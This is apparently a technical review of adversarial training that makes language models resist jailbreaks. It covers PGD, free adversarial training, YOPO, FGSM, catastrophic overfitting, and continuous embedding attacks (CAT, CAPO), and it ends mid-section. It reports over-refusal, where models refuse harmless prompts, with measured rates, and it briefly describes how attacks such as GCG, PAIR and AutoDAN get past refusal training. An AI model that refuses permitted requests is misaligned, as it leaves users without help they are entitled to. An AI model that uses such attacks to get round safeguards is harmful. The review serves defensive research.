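# Low-cost adversarial training against jailbreaks in language models, and its effect on over-refusal

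## Adversarial training, jailbreaks and over-refusal

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model to withstand inputs deliberately altered to make it fail. For each training example, an algorithm searches for a damaging alteration, the model learns to give the right output anyway, and the search repeats against the updated model. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers, where a failure is a wrong label. When the method is applied to a large language model, the failure to prevent is a harmful answer, and the right output is usually a refusal.

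The method has two drawbacks. The search takes several times more computation than the learning itself, so researchers have worked on versions that need less. A language model trained to refuse disguised harmful requests may also start to refuse harmless ones, which researchers call over-refusal. Reducing the computation could affect this second problem too, because it makes longer training practical, and longer training might increase over-refusal.

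### Why refusal training leaves gaps

A language model learns to predict text from a very large corpus and then to follow instructions. Developers then add refusal training, fine-tuning the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines such requests. A jailbreak is an attempt to get around this training. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines it as submitting a modified prompt to get an on-topic response to a request that the model has learned to avoid.

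Wei and colleagues offered two explanations for why jailbreaks work. The first is competing objectives. A model is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can word a request so that refusing conflicts with the first two objectives. The second is mismatched generalisation. Safety training covers far less of language than pretraining does, so the model can follow some forms of request that it has never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues tested both explanations by using them to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which were among the strongest safety-trained models of spring 2023. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the prompts, including every prompt in a set from the developers' own red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave before outsiders do).

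A successful attack designed from a hypothesis is decent evidence for that hypothesis, but the attack may have worked for other reasons. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treated the pair as a prominent hypothesis and the underlying reasons as insufficiently understood. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) provides some further evidence from inside the models by comparing the activations that a harmful prompt produces before and after an attack. In three language models, every attack in the comparison moved the activations away from the "refusal feature", a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. On that reading, the surface trick hardly matters, and the altered request gets through because the model no longer represents it as something to refuse.

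Refusal training can also leave a model vulnerable to jailbreaks while making it refuse many harmless requests. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on 4,000 prompts from a safety dataset and 16,000 ordinary ones. On StrongREJECT, a test that mixes plain harmful requests with disguised ones, the share of harmful answers fell from 65.5% to 34.3%. On 2,000 disguised harmful prompts from another collection, WildJailbreak, it fell only from 55.5% to 47.8%. The share of harmless test prompts that the model refused rose from 6.0% to 59.6%.

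A handful of attacks keep coming back in tests of language models:

- GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) appends a string of tokens to the request and uses the model's gradients to optimise that string.
- PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly in the light of the target's replies.
- AutoDAN breeds jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm.
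- A paraphrase attack restates the request in another wording or style.

These are all discrete attacks, which change the text itself, so a user could type in the result. A continuous attack changes the vectors of numbers that represent the prompt, either at the model's input or inside the model. This requires access to the model's internals, but continuous attacks are of interest for low-cost training because a computer can find them quickly.

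### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that later work builds on:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here f is the model, θ its parameters, x an input and y the correct output for x. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from y. The perturbation δ is the attack's change to the input, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, for instance all those that shift no pixel of an image by more than a limit ε. The inner maximum over δ is the attack on one example. The outer part adjusts θ to make the average loss under attack as small as possible.

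If training brings the inner maximum close to zero on some input, no perturbation of that input within S can fool the model, though perturbations outside S still might. S is easy to define for images, but nobody has a formula for "the same harmful request in disguise", so every method for language models has to train against a substitute. Methods that aim to save compute tend to choose the substitute that is quickest to search. Experiments are needed to determine whether resistance to the substitute carries over to real jailbreaks.

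The usual way to search S is projected gradient descent, or PGD. One step is

$$\delta^{t+1}=\Pi_S\Big(\delta^{t}+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which to change each number in the input to raise the loss. The step moves every number by a fixed amount α in that direction, and the projection Π then brings the result back inside S. Suppose each pixel can change by at most 8, α is 2, and one pixel has already moved by 7. The step increases the change to 9, and the projection cuts it back to 8. If the limit applies instead to the overall length of the vector δ, the projection shrinks the whole vector until it fits.

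PGD could stop at a poor local maximum and miss a perturbation elsewhere in S with a much higher loss. To check for this, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, and the researchers conjectured that a model robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that relies on gradients alone. The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, two collections of small images, so the conjecture is more of a working assumption for language models.

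The scheme needs a few changes for language models. The input x is now a harmful prompt, y is a refusal, and ŷ is the harmful answer the attacker wants. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, point out that this gives the attack a target. It searches for the δ that makes ŷ most probable, whereas the image version searches for the one that makes the right label least probable. (The PGD step then uses the loss on ŷ, and the plus sign becomes a minus.) The update raises the probability of the refusal under that perturbation and lowers the probability of ŷ.

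The adversarial loss does not reward the model for answering prompts, so a model that refused every prompt would satisfy it very well. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), whose method R2D2 trains on stored and regularly updated jailbreak suffixes, found that preventing this required a second loss on utility data, meaning ordinary prompts with good answers. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) writes the standard objective as the sum of an adversarial loss and a utility loss. Over-refusal therefore looks like a partial shift towards refusing every prompt, which the adversarial loss permits.

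The search also changes, because PGD alters an input by small amounts and text is made of discrete tokens, which can't be altered slightly. GCG therefore has to try large numbers of token substitutions. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that a single GCG attack takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations, and even R2D2, which reduces this number, uses 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes for one adversarial example. Attacks that rewrite the whole prompt avoid the token-by-token search, but Fu and Wang note that they need either human labour or extra computation for the model that does the rewriting. A continuous attack adds δ to the vectors, which can be changed by small amounts, so PGD works as it does on images.

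### What the search costs

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) counts the passes through the network that adversarial training needs. Each attack step needs a forward pass, which runs the input through the network to compute the loss, and a backward pass, which works back through the network to compute the gradient. The model update needs one more of each. Adversarial training with K attack steps per example therefore needs K + 1 of each pass, where ordinary training needs one. With ten attack steps, it takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training on the same examples.

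Measured times are slightly below the count. Shafahi and colleagues report that training on CIFAR-10 took 5,418 minutes with K = 7 and 780 minutes with ordinary training, a factor of 6.9 rather than 8. On the related CIFAR-100 images, training with K = 2 took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, rather than 3 times. Presumably some of the work, such as loading data, happens only once regardless of the number of attack steps. For language models, Xhonneux and colleagues say that their ten attack steps raise training time by an order of magnitude, which is consistent with these results.

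They also used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common fine-tuning method that freezes the model's original weights and trains small matrices alongside them. LoRA saves memory and somewhat reduces the compute needed for each backward pass. But each attack step still has to backpropagate through the whole network to reach the input, so the factor K + 1 stays. Utility data lowers the average because ordinary prompts need no attack. If they make up half of the examples, a run with ten attack steps takes about six times as much compute as one without attacks. Minibatch replay aims to reduce the factor itself by using each backward pass to update both the model and the perturbation.

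Adversarial training requires choosing the number of model updates and different training prompts, as well as the number of attack steps. With K attack steps per prompt, U updates on batches of B harmful prompts take roughly U × B × (K + 1) passes. With batches of ten, 110,000 passes allow 1,000 updates at K = 10 or 5,500 at K = 1. The 1,000 updates could use 10,000 prompts once each or 500 prompts twenty times each, with the same amount of compute. These choices need not have the same effect on refusals. A stronger attack teaches the model to refuse a wider range of inputs close to each harmful prompt, while many updates on few prompts may teach it little more than their phrasing.

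Comparisons between methods often change several things at once. Xhonneux and colleagues compare R2D2 with two continuous methods of their own, CAT and CAPO. R2D2 ran for 2,000 updates with a batch size of 256, while CAT ran for 780 and CAPO for 360, both with a batch size of 64. Their figure of 299 times less computation for the whole of training therefore reflects both an attack that needs less computation and a shorter run. For the attack on a single example, the reduction is 128.5-fold.

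### Measuring resistance, over-refusal and answer quality

The standard measure of resistance is the attack success rate. Mazeika and colleagues define it, for a harmful behaviour b and N attack prompts, as

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c\big(f_T(x_i),\,b\big)$$

where f_T(x_i) is the model's answer to the i-th attack prompt, T tokens long, and the classifier c returns 1 if the answer carries out the behaviour and 0 if it does not. T looks like a technicality. But with the phrase-matching metrics of earlier work, Mazeika and colleagues found that the choice of T alone could change the rate by up to 30%, and they counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in the literature. Their benchmark HarmBench fixes T at 512 and supplies 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them purely textual. Attack success rates from studies with different set-ups say little when placed side by side.

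*OR-Bench* (2024) uses the common definition of over-refusal, in which a model declines to give a helpful response although a safe and plausible one exists. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test prompts that the model refuses. OR-Bench generates borderline prompts automatically and at scale. *XSTest* (2023) uses a smaller set of safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, and attributes the refusals it found to over-sensitivity to particular words and phrases. A model's rate can differ greatly between the two tests, so it is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), an audit of 21 open models, found that Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench and 1.56% of those in XSTest, while Teuken-7B refused 4.62% and 11.11%, respectively.

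Measured over-refusal also depends on how refusals are counted. Nguyen and colleagues tested a fine-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, on XSTest and found 36.0% over-refusal when they matched stock refusal phrases but 0.0% when they used the safety classifier LlamaGuard-3, which is built to detect harmful content and finds none in a needless refusal. For the base model, which has no set phrases for refusing, matching gave the lower rate, 0.4% compared with 3.2% from the classifier. Language models explicitly instructed to label refusals do much better. Al Hasan and Biswas used two such judges from different developers, and the judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, though their rates of compliance with harmful prompts correlated at only 0.356.

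Researchers usually measure answer quality with MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, or MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations that a strong language model grades. Xhonneux and colleagues observe that the standard version of MMLU leaves out the chat template, the markers that indicate a conversation with a user. A model may therefore score well on MMLU even if it refuses most requests in conversation.

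A model that gives the same refusal to every message has a 0% attack success rate, and its MMLU score without the template may still be good. But its over-refusal rate is 100% and its MT-Bench answers are worthless. A model that obeys every request gives good answers and never over-refuses, but it has no resistance to attacks. A model that produces only gibberish would score 0% on both attack success and over-refusal, so only a test of answer quality would detect the failure.

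Real models fall between these extremes. On OR-Bench, Al Hasan and Biswas found that Airavata-7B refused many harmless prompts but still complied with 11.70% of the harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B kept both rates below 1%. The correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance across all the models was −0.032, but the sample is small enough that the true correlation could be moderate in either direction. The harmful prompts also came from the benchmarks themselves, with no attack optimised against each model. More importantly, these were finished models from different developers with different training data, so the correlation doesn't show whether the two rates move together as one model receives more adversarial training. Testing that requires a series of runs on the same model.

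## Free adversarial training on image classifiers

Shafahi and colleagues introduced minibatch replay for image classifiers under the name "free adversarial training". Their experiments show how much resistance and ordinary performance a model loses when the attack used in training takes less compute. They can't show anything about over-refusal, because a classifier has no way to refuse. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly when an attack alters them.

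### How minibatch replay works

The backward pass that computes the gradient for the perturbation δ can also yield the gradient for the parameters θ at little extra cost. Free adversarial training uses both:

1. Take a minibatch of images and add the current δ, which is zero at the very start of training.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, which gives the gradients for θ and δ together.
3. Update θ to lower the loss.
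4. Update δ to raise the loss, moving every number in it by the full limit ε and clipping the result to between −ε and ε.
5. Go back to step 2 with the same images and the new δ, until the images have had m passes.
6. Move on to the next minibatch and keep δ as it is.

In symbols, with τ for the learning rate, each pass does the following:

$$(g_\theta,\,g_\delta)=\nabla_{(\theta,\delta)}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\tau g_\theta,\qquad \delta\leftarrow\Pi_S\big(\delta+\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}(g_\delta)\big)$$

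If training did not repeat each minibatch, it would perturb every image only with a δ computed for other images. With m = 8, the first pass uses the δ left over from the previous minibatch, and the eighth uses δ after seven update steps against the current images. Repeating each minibatch m times makes each epoch (one run through the whole training set) m times as long, so Shafahi and colleagues divide the number of epochs by m.

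Suppose training is scheduled for E epochs of B minibatches. PGD training with K attack steps needs E·B·(K + 1) passes. Replay needs (E/m)·B·m = E·B, the same as ordinary training. With 200 epochs, 400 minibatches and K = 7, that is 640,000 passes for PGD training and 80,000 for replay. Both methods update the model 80,000 times, but PGD training uses each image in 200 separate epochs, while replay with m = 8 uses it in only 25.

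### Accuracy and training time

Shafahi and colleagues trained a large network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 on the usual 0–255 pixel scale, and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Replay, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Replay, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Replay, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
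| Replay, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| PGD, K = 7 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

At m = 8, replay matches PGD training on robust accuracy in about a seventh of the time, but its clean accuracy is a little over one point lower. Clean accuracy keeps falling as m grows, while robust accuracy levels off around m = 8. Five repeats at m = 8 varied by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, though the PGD row comes from a single published model. On CIFAR-100, replay with m = 8 beat PGD training with K = 7 on both measures, with 62.13% clean and 25.88% robust accuracy against 59.87% and 22.76%.

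The results on ImageNet, a collection of over a million larger images in 1,000 classes, are less favourable. With ε = 2, robust accuracy against a 50-step PGD attack was 36.3% at m = 2, peaked at 43.4% at m = 4, and fell to 40.0% at m = 8. Clean accuracy fell from 71.2% to 64.4% and then 58.1% across the same settings. The peak may come earlier because training visits each image half as many times at m = 8 as at m = 4.

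Shafahi and colleagues compared replay directly with PGD training on ImageNet only at ε = 4. Replay with m = 4 took 3,016 minutes and reached 31.8% robust accuracy. PGD training with two attack steps took 10,435 minutes and reached 36.3%, and its clean accuracy was also about four points higher. A deeper network trained with replay reached 36.0% robust accuracy in roughly 2.4 times the smaller network's replay time, which is still less than the PGD run took. Using replay on a deeper network is therefore a reasonable option for someone with a fixed compute budget and a free choice of network, but it doesn't help anyone who has to make one particular model robust.

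### What replay gives up

PGD training keeps the parameters θ fixed while the attack runs, so the model trains on a perturbation computed against its current parameters. Free adversarial training updates the model after every attack step, so each step uses the gradient at the old parameters, but the next pass applies the result to the new ones. This mismatch should be small when the learning rate is low and larger when it is high.

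Another problem is that the δ carried over to a new minibatch comes from different images, so it is unlikely to be a strong attack on the new ones until a few steps have adjusted it. *SORA* (2026), a study of fast adversarial training, links this part of the method to universal adversarial perturbations, which are single perturbations that fool a network on many images. If such perturbations exist, a leftover δ could still be a better start than zero.

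Replay also feeds the model the same examples several times in a row. Shafahi and colleagues worried that the model might forget a class whose informative images all fell into a few early minibatches. To measure the effect of repetition alone, they trained networks with replay but without any attack. Accuracy dropped sharply for large m, but even at m = 16 it stayed above the clean accuracy of the PGD-trained models, so repetition probably explains only part of free adversarial training's loss of clean accuracy. *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (2020) raises the related objection that a classifier may overfit if it trains repeatedly on a minibatch dominated by one category. A batch of similar harmful prompts would be unbalanced in the same way.

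Reusing the attack's gradients directly can also make training unstable, as happened with *Fast AdvProp* (2022), a method that trains on clean and adversarial images together. The suspected cause was batch normalisation, which rescales each activation using statistics of the whole minibatch. Training passes used the current minibatch's statistics and attack passes used long-run averages, so the gradients came from slightly different networks. Switching the attack to the current statistics made training accuracy implausibly high, because information leaked between the images in a batch. Shuffling the images into different subsets fixed the leak. Most language models normalise each token separately, so they should avoid this particular problem.

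### YOPO: attack steps through the first layer only

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, made most of the attack steps cheaper. Their method, YOPO, splits the network into its first layer f₀ and everything after it. By the chain rule, the gradient for the perturbation is a product of two factors:

$$\nabla_\delta L = p\cdot\nabla_\delta f_0(x+\delta),\qquad p=\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_0}$$

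Computing p takes a full forward and backward pass. The other factor involves only the first layer, so it needs very little computation. YOPO-m-n computes p m times, each time holding it fixed for n attack steps through the first layer. The attack therefore takes m × n steps but only m full passes. YOPO-5-2, for example, takes ten steps with five full passes.

Zhang and colleagues justified the split with Pontryagin's maximum principle, a theorem from optimal control that gives conditions for an optimum layer by layer. In those conditions, the perturbation appears only with the first layer's parameters. The shortcut is an approximation, because p changes as δ moves. Comparing YOPO-3-5 with YOPO-5-3 shows how holding p fixed reduces robustness. Both take fifteen attack steps, but on a large CIFAR-10 network the version with three full passes reached 43.04% robust accuracy, while the version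 with five reached 47.98%.

YOPO also updates the parameters θ only once per visit to a minibatch, whereas free adversarial training updates them on each of its m replays. YOPO adds up the gradients from its m full passes and applies them after the last one. FreeLB, a method for language models, also uses this technique, called gradient accumulation. Zhang and colleagues remark that free adversarial training is essentially YOPO-m-1 with the updates applied immediately. They preferred to wait because of momentum, which adds a running average of past gradients to each update. They warn that overfitting becomes a serious problem if this average builds up over several versions of one minibatch. Waiting also keeps θ fixed during the attack, so δ is not computed against outdated parameters.

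On the large network, YOPO-5-3 took 476 minutes and reached 47.98% robust accuracy, while PGD training with K = 10 took 2,713 minutes and reached 47.04%. YOPO's attack takes less computation, which cuts the passes per minibatch from eleven to five, but this accounts for only a factor of 2.2 in the 5.7-fold speedup. The remaining factor of 2.6 comes from training for 40 epochs instead of 105. Zhang and colleagues argue that YOPO converges in fewer epochs because it learns from every intermediate perturbation. But they trained PGD for 105 epochs because that was common practice, and a shorter PGD run might have done nearly as well.

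In the same comparison, free adversarial training with m = 8 took 667 minutes and reached 47.00%. Shafahi and colleagues replied that they had run it with m = 10 on the same wider network and batch size and reached 48.03%. So the two methods look about equally robust on CIFAR-10, with YOPO somewhat faster.

### One attack step from a random start

The oldest way to save compute is to take a single attack step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) starts from the unaltered image and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Researchers had long dismissed it for training, because models trained this way resisted FGSM and collapsed under PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, wondered why free adversarial training, which also takes full-size steps of ε, did not collapse. The difference they picked out was the starting point, since replay begins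 each minibatch with a leftover δ and FGSM begins with zero. So they started FGSM from a random perturbation η inside the limit:

$$\delta=\Pi_S\Big(\eta+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\eta),y)\big)\Big)$$

"Fast is better than free" tests several versions of FGSM adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. It measures robust accuracy against an attack that takes 50 PGD steps from each of ten random starts. Training with perturbations initialized at zero gave 0.00% robust accuracy. Starting from the previous minibatch's perturbation gave 42.37%, and a random start gave 44.01%. With the random start, raising the step size α from 8 to 10 increased robust accuracy to 46.06%, but raising it to 16 reduced robust accuracy to 0.00%.

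This method needs two passes per minibatch, one for the attack and one for the update, so an epoch costs twice as much as with replay. It still finished sooner. Wong and colleagues gave all the methods two standard accelerations, lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls once over the whole run. They then looked for the shortest run that reached 45% robust accuracy. The passes and updates per image in this table follow from their epoch counts:

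| Training | Visits to each image | Passes per image | Model updates per image | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, K = 7 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 17.49 |
| Replay, m = 8 | 10 | 80 | 80 | 17.44 |
| One step, random start | 15 | 30 | 15 | 6.34 |

Replay's advantage over PGD training disappeared here. Both needed ten visits to each image and eight passes per visit, so making eight times as many updates had no measurable benefit for replay. This may be because replay needed a lower learning rate. Wong and colleagues set each method's peak rate as high as it would go without training diverging, and for replay that was 0.04, a fifth of the rate used for the other two methods. Eight small updates on one minibatch may do about as much as one large update.

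The accuracy target in that comparison is fairly low, and PGD training gains more from a longer run. With 40 epochs, PGD training reached 50.69% robust accuracy in 69 minutes, while 96 epochs of replay (twelve visits to each image) reached 46.18% in 21 minutes. On ImageNet at ε = 2, one-step training took 12 hours and replay took 52, and their robust accuracy was nearly the same, at about 43%. Replay's clean accuracy was 3.5 points higher at ε = 2 and 5 points higher at ε = 4. The one-step runs also benefited from a schedule that starts with smaller images. Wong and colleagues got less robust models when they tried that schedule with replay, but they note that they had not tuned it for replay.

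### Catastrophic overfitting

The zeros in these experiments come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. A model trained on one-step attacks becomes moderately robust, then loses all resistance to multi-step attacks within an epoch or two.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked one such run on CIFAR-10 in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Anyone who measured only accuracy under FGSM would have wrongly concluded that the model had become more robust.

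The collapse happens because FGSM, a one-step attack, relies on the loss being linear around the image. If the gradient is the same everywhere within the perturbation limit, FGSM finds the worst perturbation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close the loss is to linear using gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradients at an image x and at a random nearby point x + η. A value of 1 means the loss is locally linear, and a value near 0 means the two gradients are nearly unrelated. During the collapse, alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05. The gradient at the image then no longer indicated where the loss was high, so FGSM produced harmless perturbations and the model trained on those.

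Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with one layer of four filters, so it doesn't require a deep network. One of the filters had become an edge detector that amplifies small noise. Setting it to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, which is good evidence that this filter caused the nonlinearity. They could not find a comparable cause in deep networks.

In CIFAR-10 experiments, a random start raised the largest ε at which one-step training works from 6 to 9, but robust accuracy was zero again at 10. Free adversarial training and two-step PGD training also collapsed, though at a larger ε than plain FGSM training. The collapse also depends on the data, since plain FGSM training on ImageNet did not collapse at ε = 2 or ε = 4.

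### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought that a random start helps by making the perturbations more varied. FGSM from zero changes each pixel by exactly ε, up or down, so training never includes the values in between. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by forcing the perturbations in ordinary PGD training to those extremes. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for unmodified PGD training, so variety can't be essential. Free adversarial training also works at ε = 8 with little variety. In the published algorithm, δ starts at zero and moves in steps of ε, so each of its entries is always −ε, 0 or ε.

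Their own explanation was size. After a random start and clipping, the perturbation is shorter on average than a full FGSM step, and the linear approximation is better over short distances. At ε = 8 with α = 10, the average length equals that of a plain FGSM step of about 7. Plain FGSM with a step of 7 and no randomness did reach 45.35% robust accuracy, against 45.60% with the random start. (Both runs stopped early, before any collapse.)

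de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, then found a method that avoids the collapse with perturbations that are larger on average. Size therefore can't be the whole explanation either, although shrinking the step clearly helps. All the successful methods seem to keep the loss close to linear around the training images, by one route or another.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one training minibatch after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy under the attack suddenly dropped. This raised the robust accuracy of plain FGSM from 0% to 38.86%. But training ended before the model had finished learning, and clean accuracy was 71.14%, about 14 points below that of a full run with a random start.

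Andriushchenko and Flammarion went after the nonlinearity itself. Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the loss that grows as gradient alignment falls:

$$\Omega=\mathbb{E}_{x,\eta}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\,\nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\Big]$$

With this penalty, one-step training did not collapse even at ε = 32 or after 200 epochs. However, minimising the penalty requires differentiating through a gradient, which made training about three times slower than plain FGSM and lost much of the time that one-step training had saved. Training beyond 30 epochs also made the models slightly less robust on test images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute this to robust overfitting, a gradual decline that also affects multi-step training and that GradAlign does not address.

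The method from de Jorge and colleagues, N-FGSM, costs no more than a random start. It adds stronger noise to the image, drawn from a range of twice ε, takes one step of size ε from there, and leaves out the clipping:

$$x_{\text{train}}=x+\eta+\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\eta),y)\big),\qquad \eta\sim\text{Uniform}[-2\varepsilon,2\varepsilon]$$

Clipping had removed part of the attack step, so with strong noise the final perturbation was close to random. Without clipping, the full step remains. Across a range of perturbation limits on three image datasets, N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign with a third of the compute. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) arrived at nearly the same method by simplifying GradAlign step by step. They found that they could drop the alignment penalty as long as they kept the noise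 on the image.

### The state of research in 2026

Later work has mostly tried to get more robustness out of a single attack step. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, trained many of the methods on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 and tested them with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Hours |
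|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 75.99% | 41.38% | 0.30 |
| One step, random start | 84.32% | 43.34% | 0.86 |
| N-FGSM | 81.21% | 45.17% | 0.58 |
| GradAlign | 82.93% | 45.75% | 3.02 |
| FGSM-PGI | 81.48% | 48.41% | 0.89 |
| PGD, K = 10 | 81.53% | 48.33% | 2.34 |

FGSM-PGI stores the perturbation it finds for each image and starts from it in the next epoch. Like free adversarial training, it reuses earlier perturbations, but it doesn't repeat each minibatch, and it always reuses a perturbation on the same image. In this test, it matched ten-step PGD training in well under half the time, but needed extra memory to store the perturbations.

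Replay was the fastest method in the table and also the weakest, but the training times are only a rough guide. Ordinary training took 0.57 hours on the same hardware, almost twice as long as replay, though both should need the same number of passes. Replay may therefore have had less training than the other methods. The loss function that You and Lee proposed, which bounds the adversarial loss from above, raised replay's accuracy under AutoAttack to 42.82% but lowered its clean accuracy to 72.98%.

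Catastrophic overfitting remains the central problem in this field. *SORA* includes plain FGSM training in its experiments to test whether newer methods overcome this problem, and still runs free adversarial training with m = 8 as a baseline. Researchers still work mainly with small images and a fixed ε, where they can check an attack that takes little compute against a much stronger one of the same kind.

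Theory is little help in deciding how long to train. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) studied adversarial training of a linear classifier, a case simple enough that the worst perturbation has an exact formula. They proved that for any perturbation limit and any number of updates, there is a dataset on which the loss is still a fixed distance above its minimum. In ordinary training of the same classifier, large steps speed up convergence after an unstable initial phase. In adversarial training they may not, and the loss can keep rising from time to time however long training lasts.

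## CAT and CAPO: attacks on word embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues used PGD to attack the token embeddings instead of searching through text. These embeddings are the vectors that the model first looks up for each token. A perturbed embedding usually matches no token, so nobody could type the attack into a chat window, and resistance to it may not carry over to real jailbreaks.

CAT (continuous adversarial training) trains a model on harmful prompts and utility data, while CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimisation) uses only harmful prompts.

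### Ten gradient steps on the embeddings

Suppose a prompt x has n tokens, and the model represents each token by an embedding of k numbers. A suffix attack can append any m tokens to the prompt. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a suffix of 20, that gives about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes. The embedding attack leaves the tokens alone and adds a vector δᵢ to the embedding of each one, within a limit on its length:

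$$T_{\text{cont}}(x)=\big\{\delta\in\mathbb{R}^{n\times k}\;:\;\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every token } i\big\}$$

Xhonneux and colleagues set ε relative to the average length of the model's embeddings, so with ε = 0.05 the attack can shift each embedding by about 5% of that length. They used 0.05 or 0.075 for the three larger models. For the two smaller models, they report 0.1 in their description of the experiments but 0.3 in their list of CAT settings.

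Each attack step is a PGD step towards the harmful answer ŷ:

$$\delta^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(\delta^{t}+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^{t})\big)\Big)$$

The projection Π acts on each δᵢ separately. After ten steps, the model trains on the perturbed prompt, and the correct output is always the refusal "Sorry, I can't do that." The harmful prompts come from HarmBench's training data.

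To save memory, Xhonneux and colleagues applied LoRA to all the linear layers and stored the model's weights with 4 bits per number.

### CAT's loss cut-offs

CAT uses the same kinds of loss as R2D2: a toward loss that rewards the refusal, an away loss that penalises the harmful answer, and a utility loss on ordinary conversations. It trains on seven ordinary examples for every harmful one.

The away loss is the logarithm of the harmful answer's probability, so it has no minimum. Training can keep lowering it long after the attack has stopped working. In preliminary runs, the away loss tended to dominate, and the models it dominated generally stopped answering harmless requests. The toward loss caused similar problems. CAT therefore flattens each of these losses, L′, below a cut-off c:

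$$L=\begin{cases}L' & \text{if } L'>c\\ 0.999\,c+0.001\,L' & \text{if } L'\le c\end{cases}$$

(The published formula swaps the two cases, which would weaken the loss while it is still high. The appendix describes the version given here.) Below the cut-off, the gradient is a thousand times smaller. The usual cut-offs are 0.5 for the toward loss and −5 for the away loss. If these are averages per token, these losses almost stop changing the model once it gives the refusal's tokens a typical probability of about 61% and the harmful answer's tokens less than 0.7%. This limits how far training can shift the model towards refusing, without using extra compute.

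Xhonneux and colleagues tried their attack with R2D2's away loss, −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of a harmful answer. This loss can't fall below zero, so it seems to need no cut-off, but they couldn't find a model trained with it that was both robust and useful.

### CAPO's preference loss

CAPO adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another and compares it with a frozen copy of the original model, θ₀. Here the preferred answer is the refusal y and the other is the harmful answer ŷ. CAPO first measures how far the preference has moved:

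$$h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)}$$

It then minimises the squared distance from a fixed target, a loss known as identity preference optimisation (IPO):

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(h-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2\Big]$$

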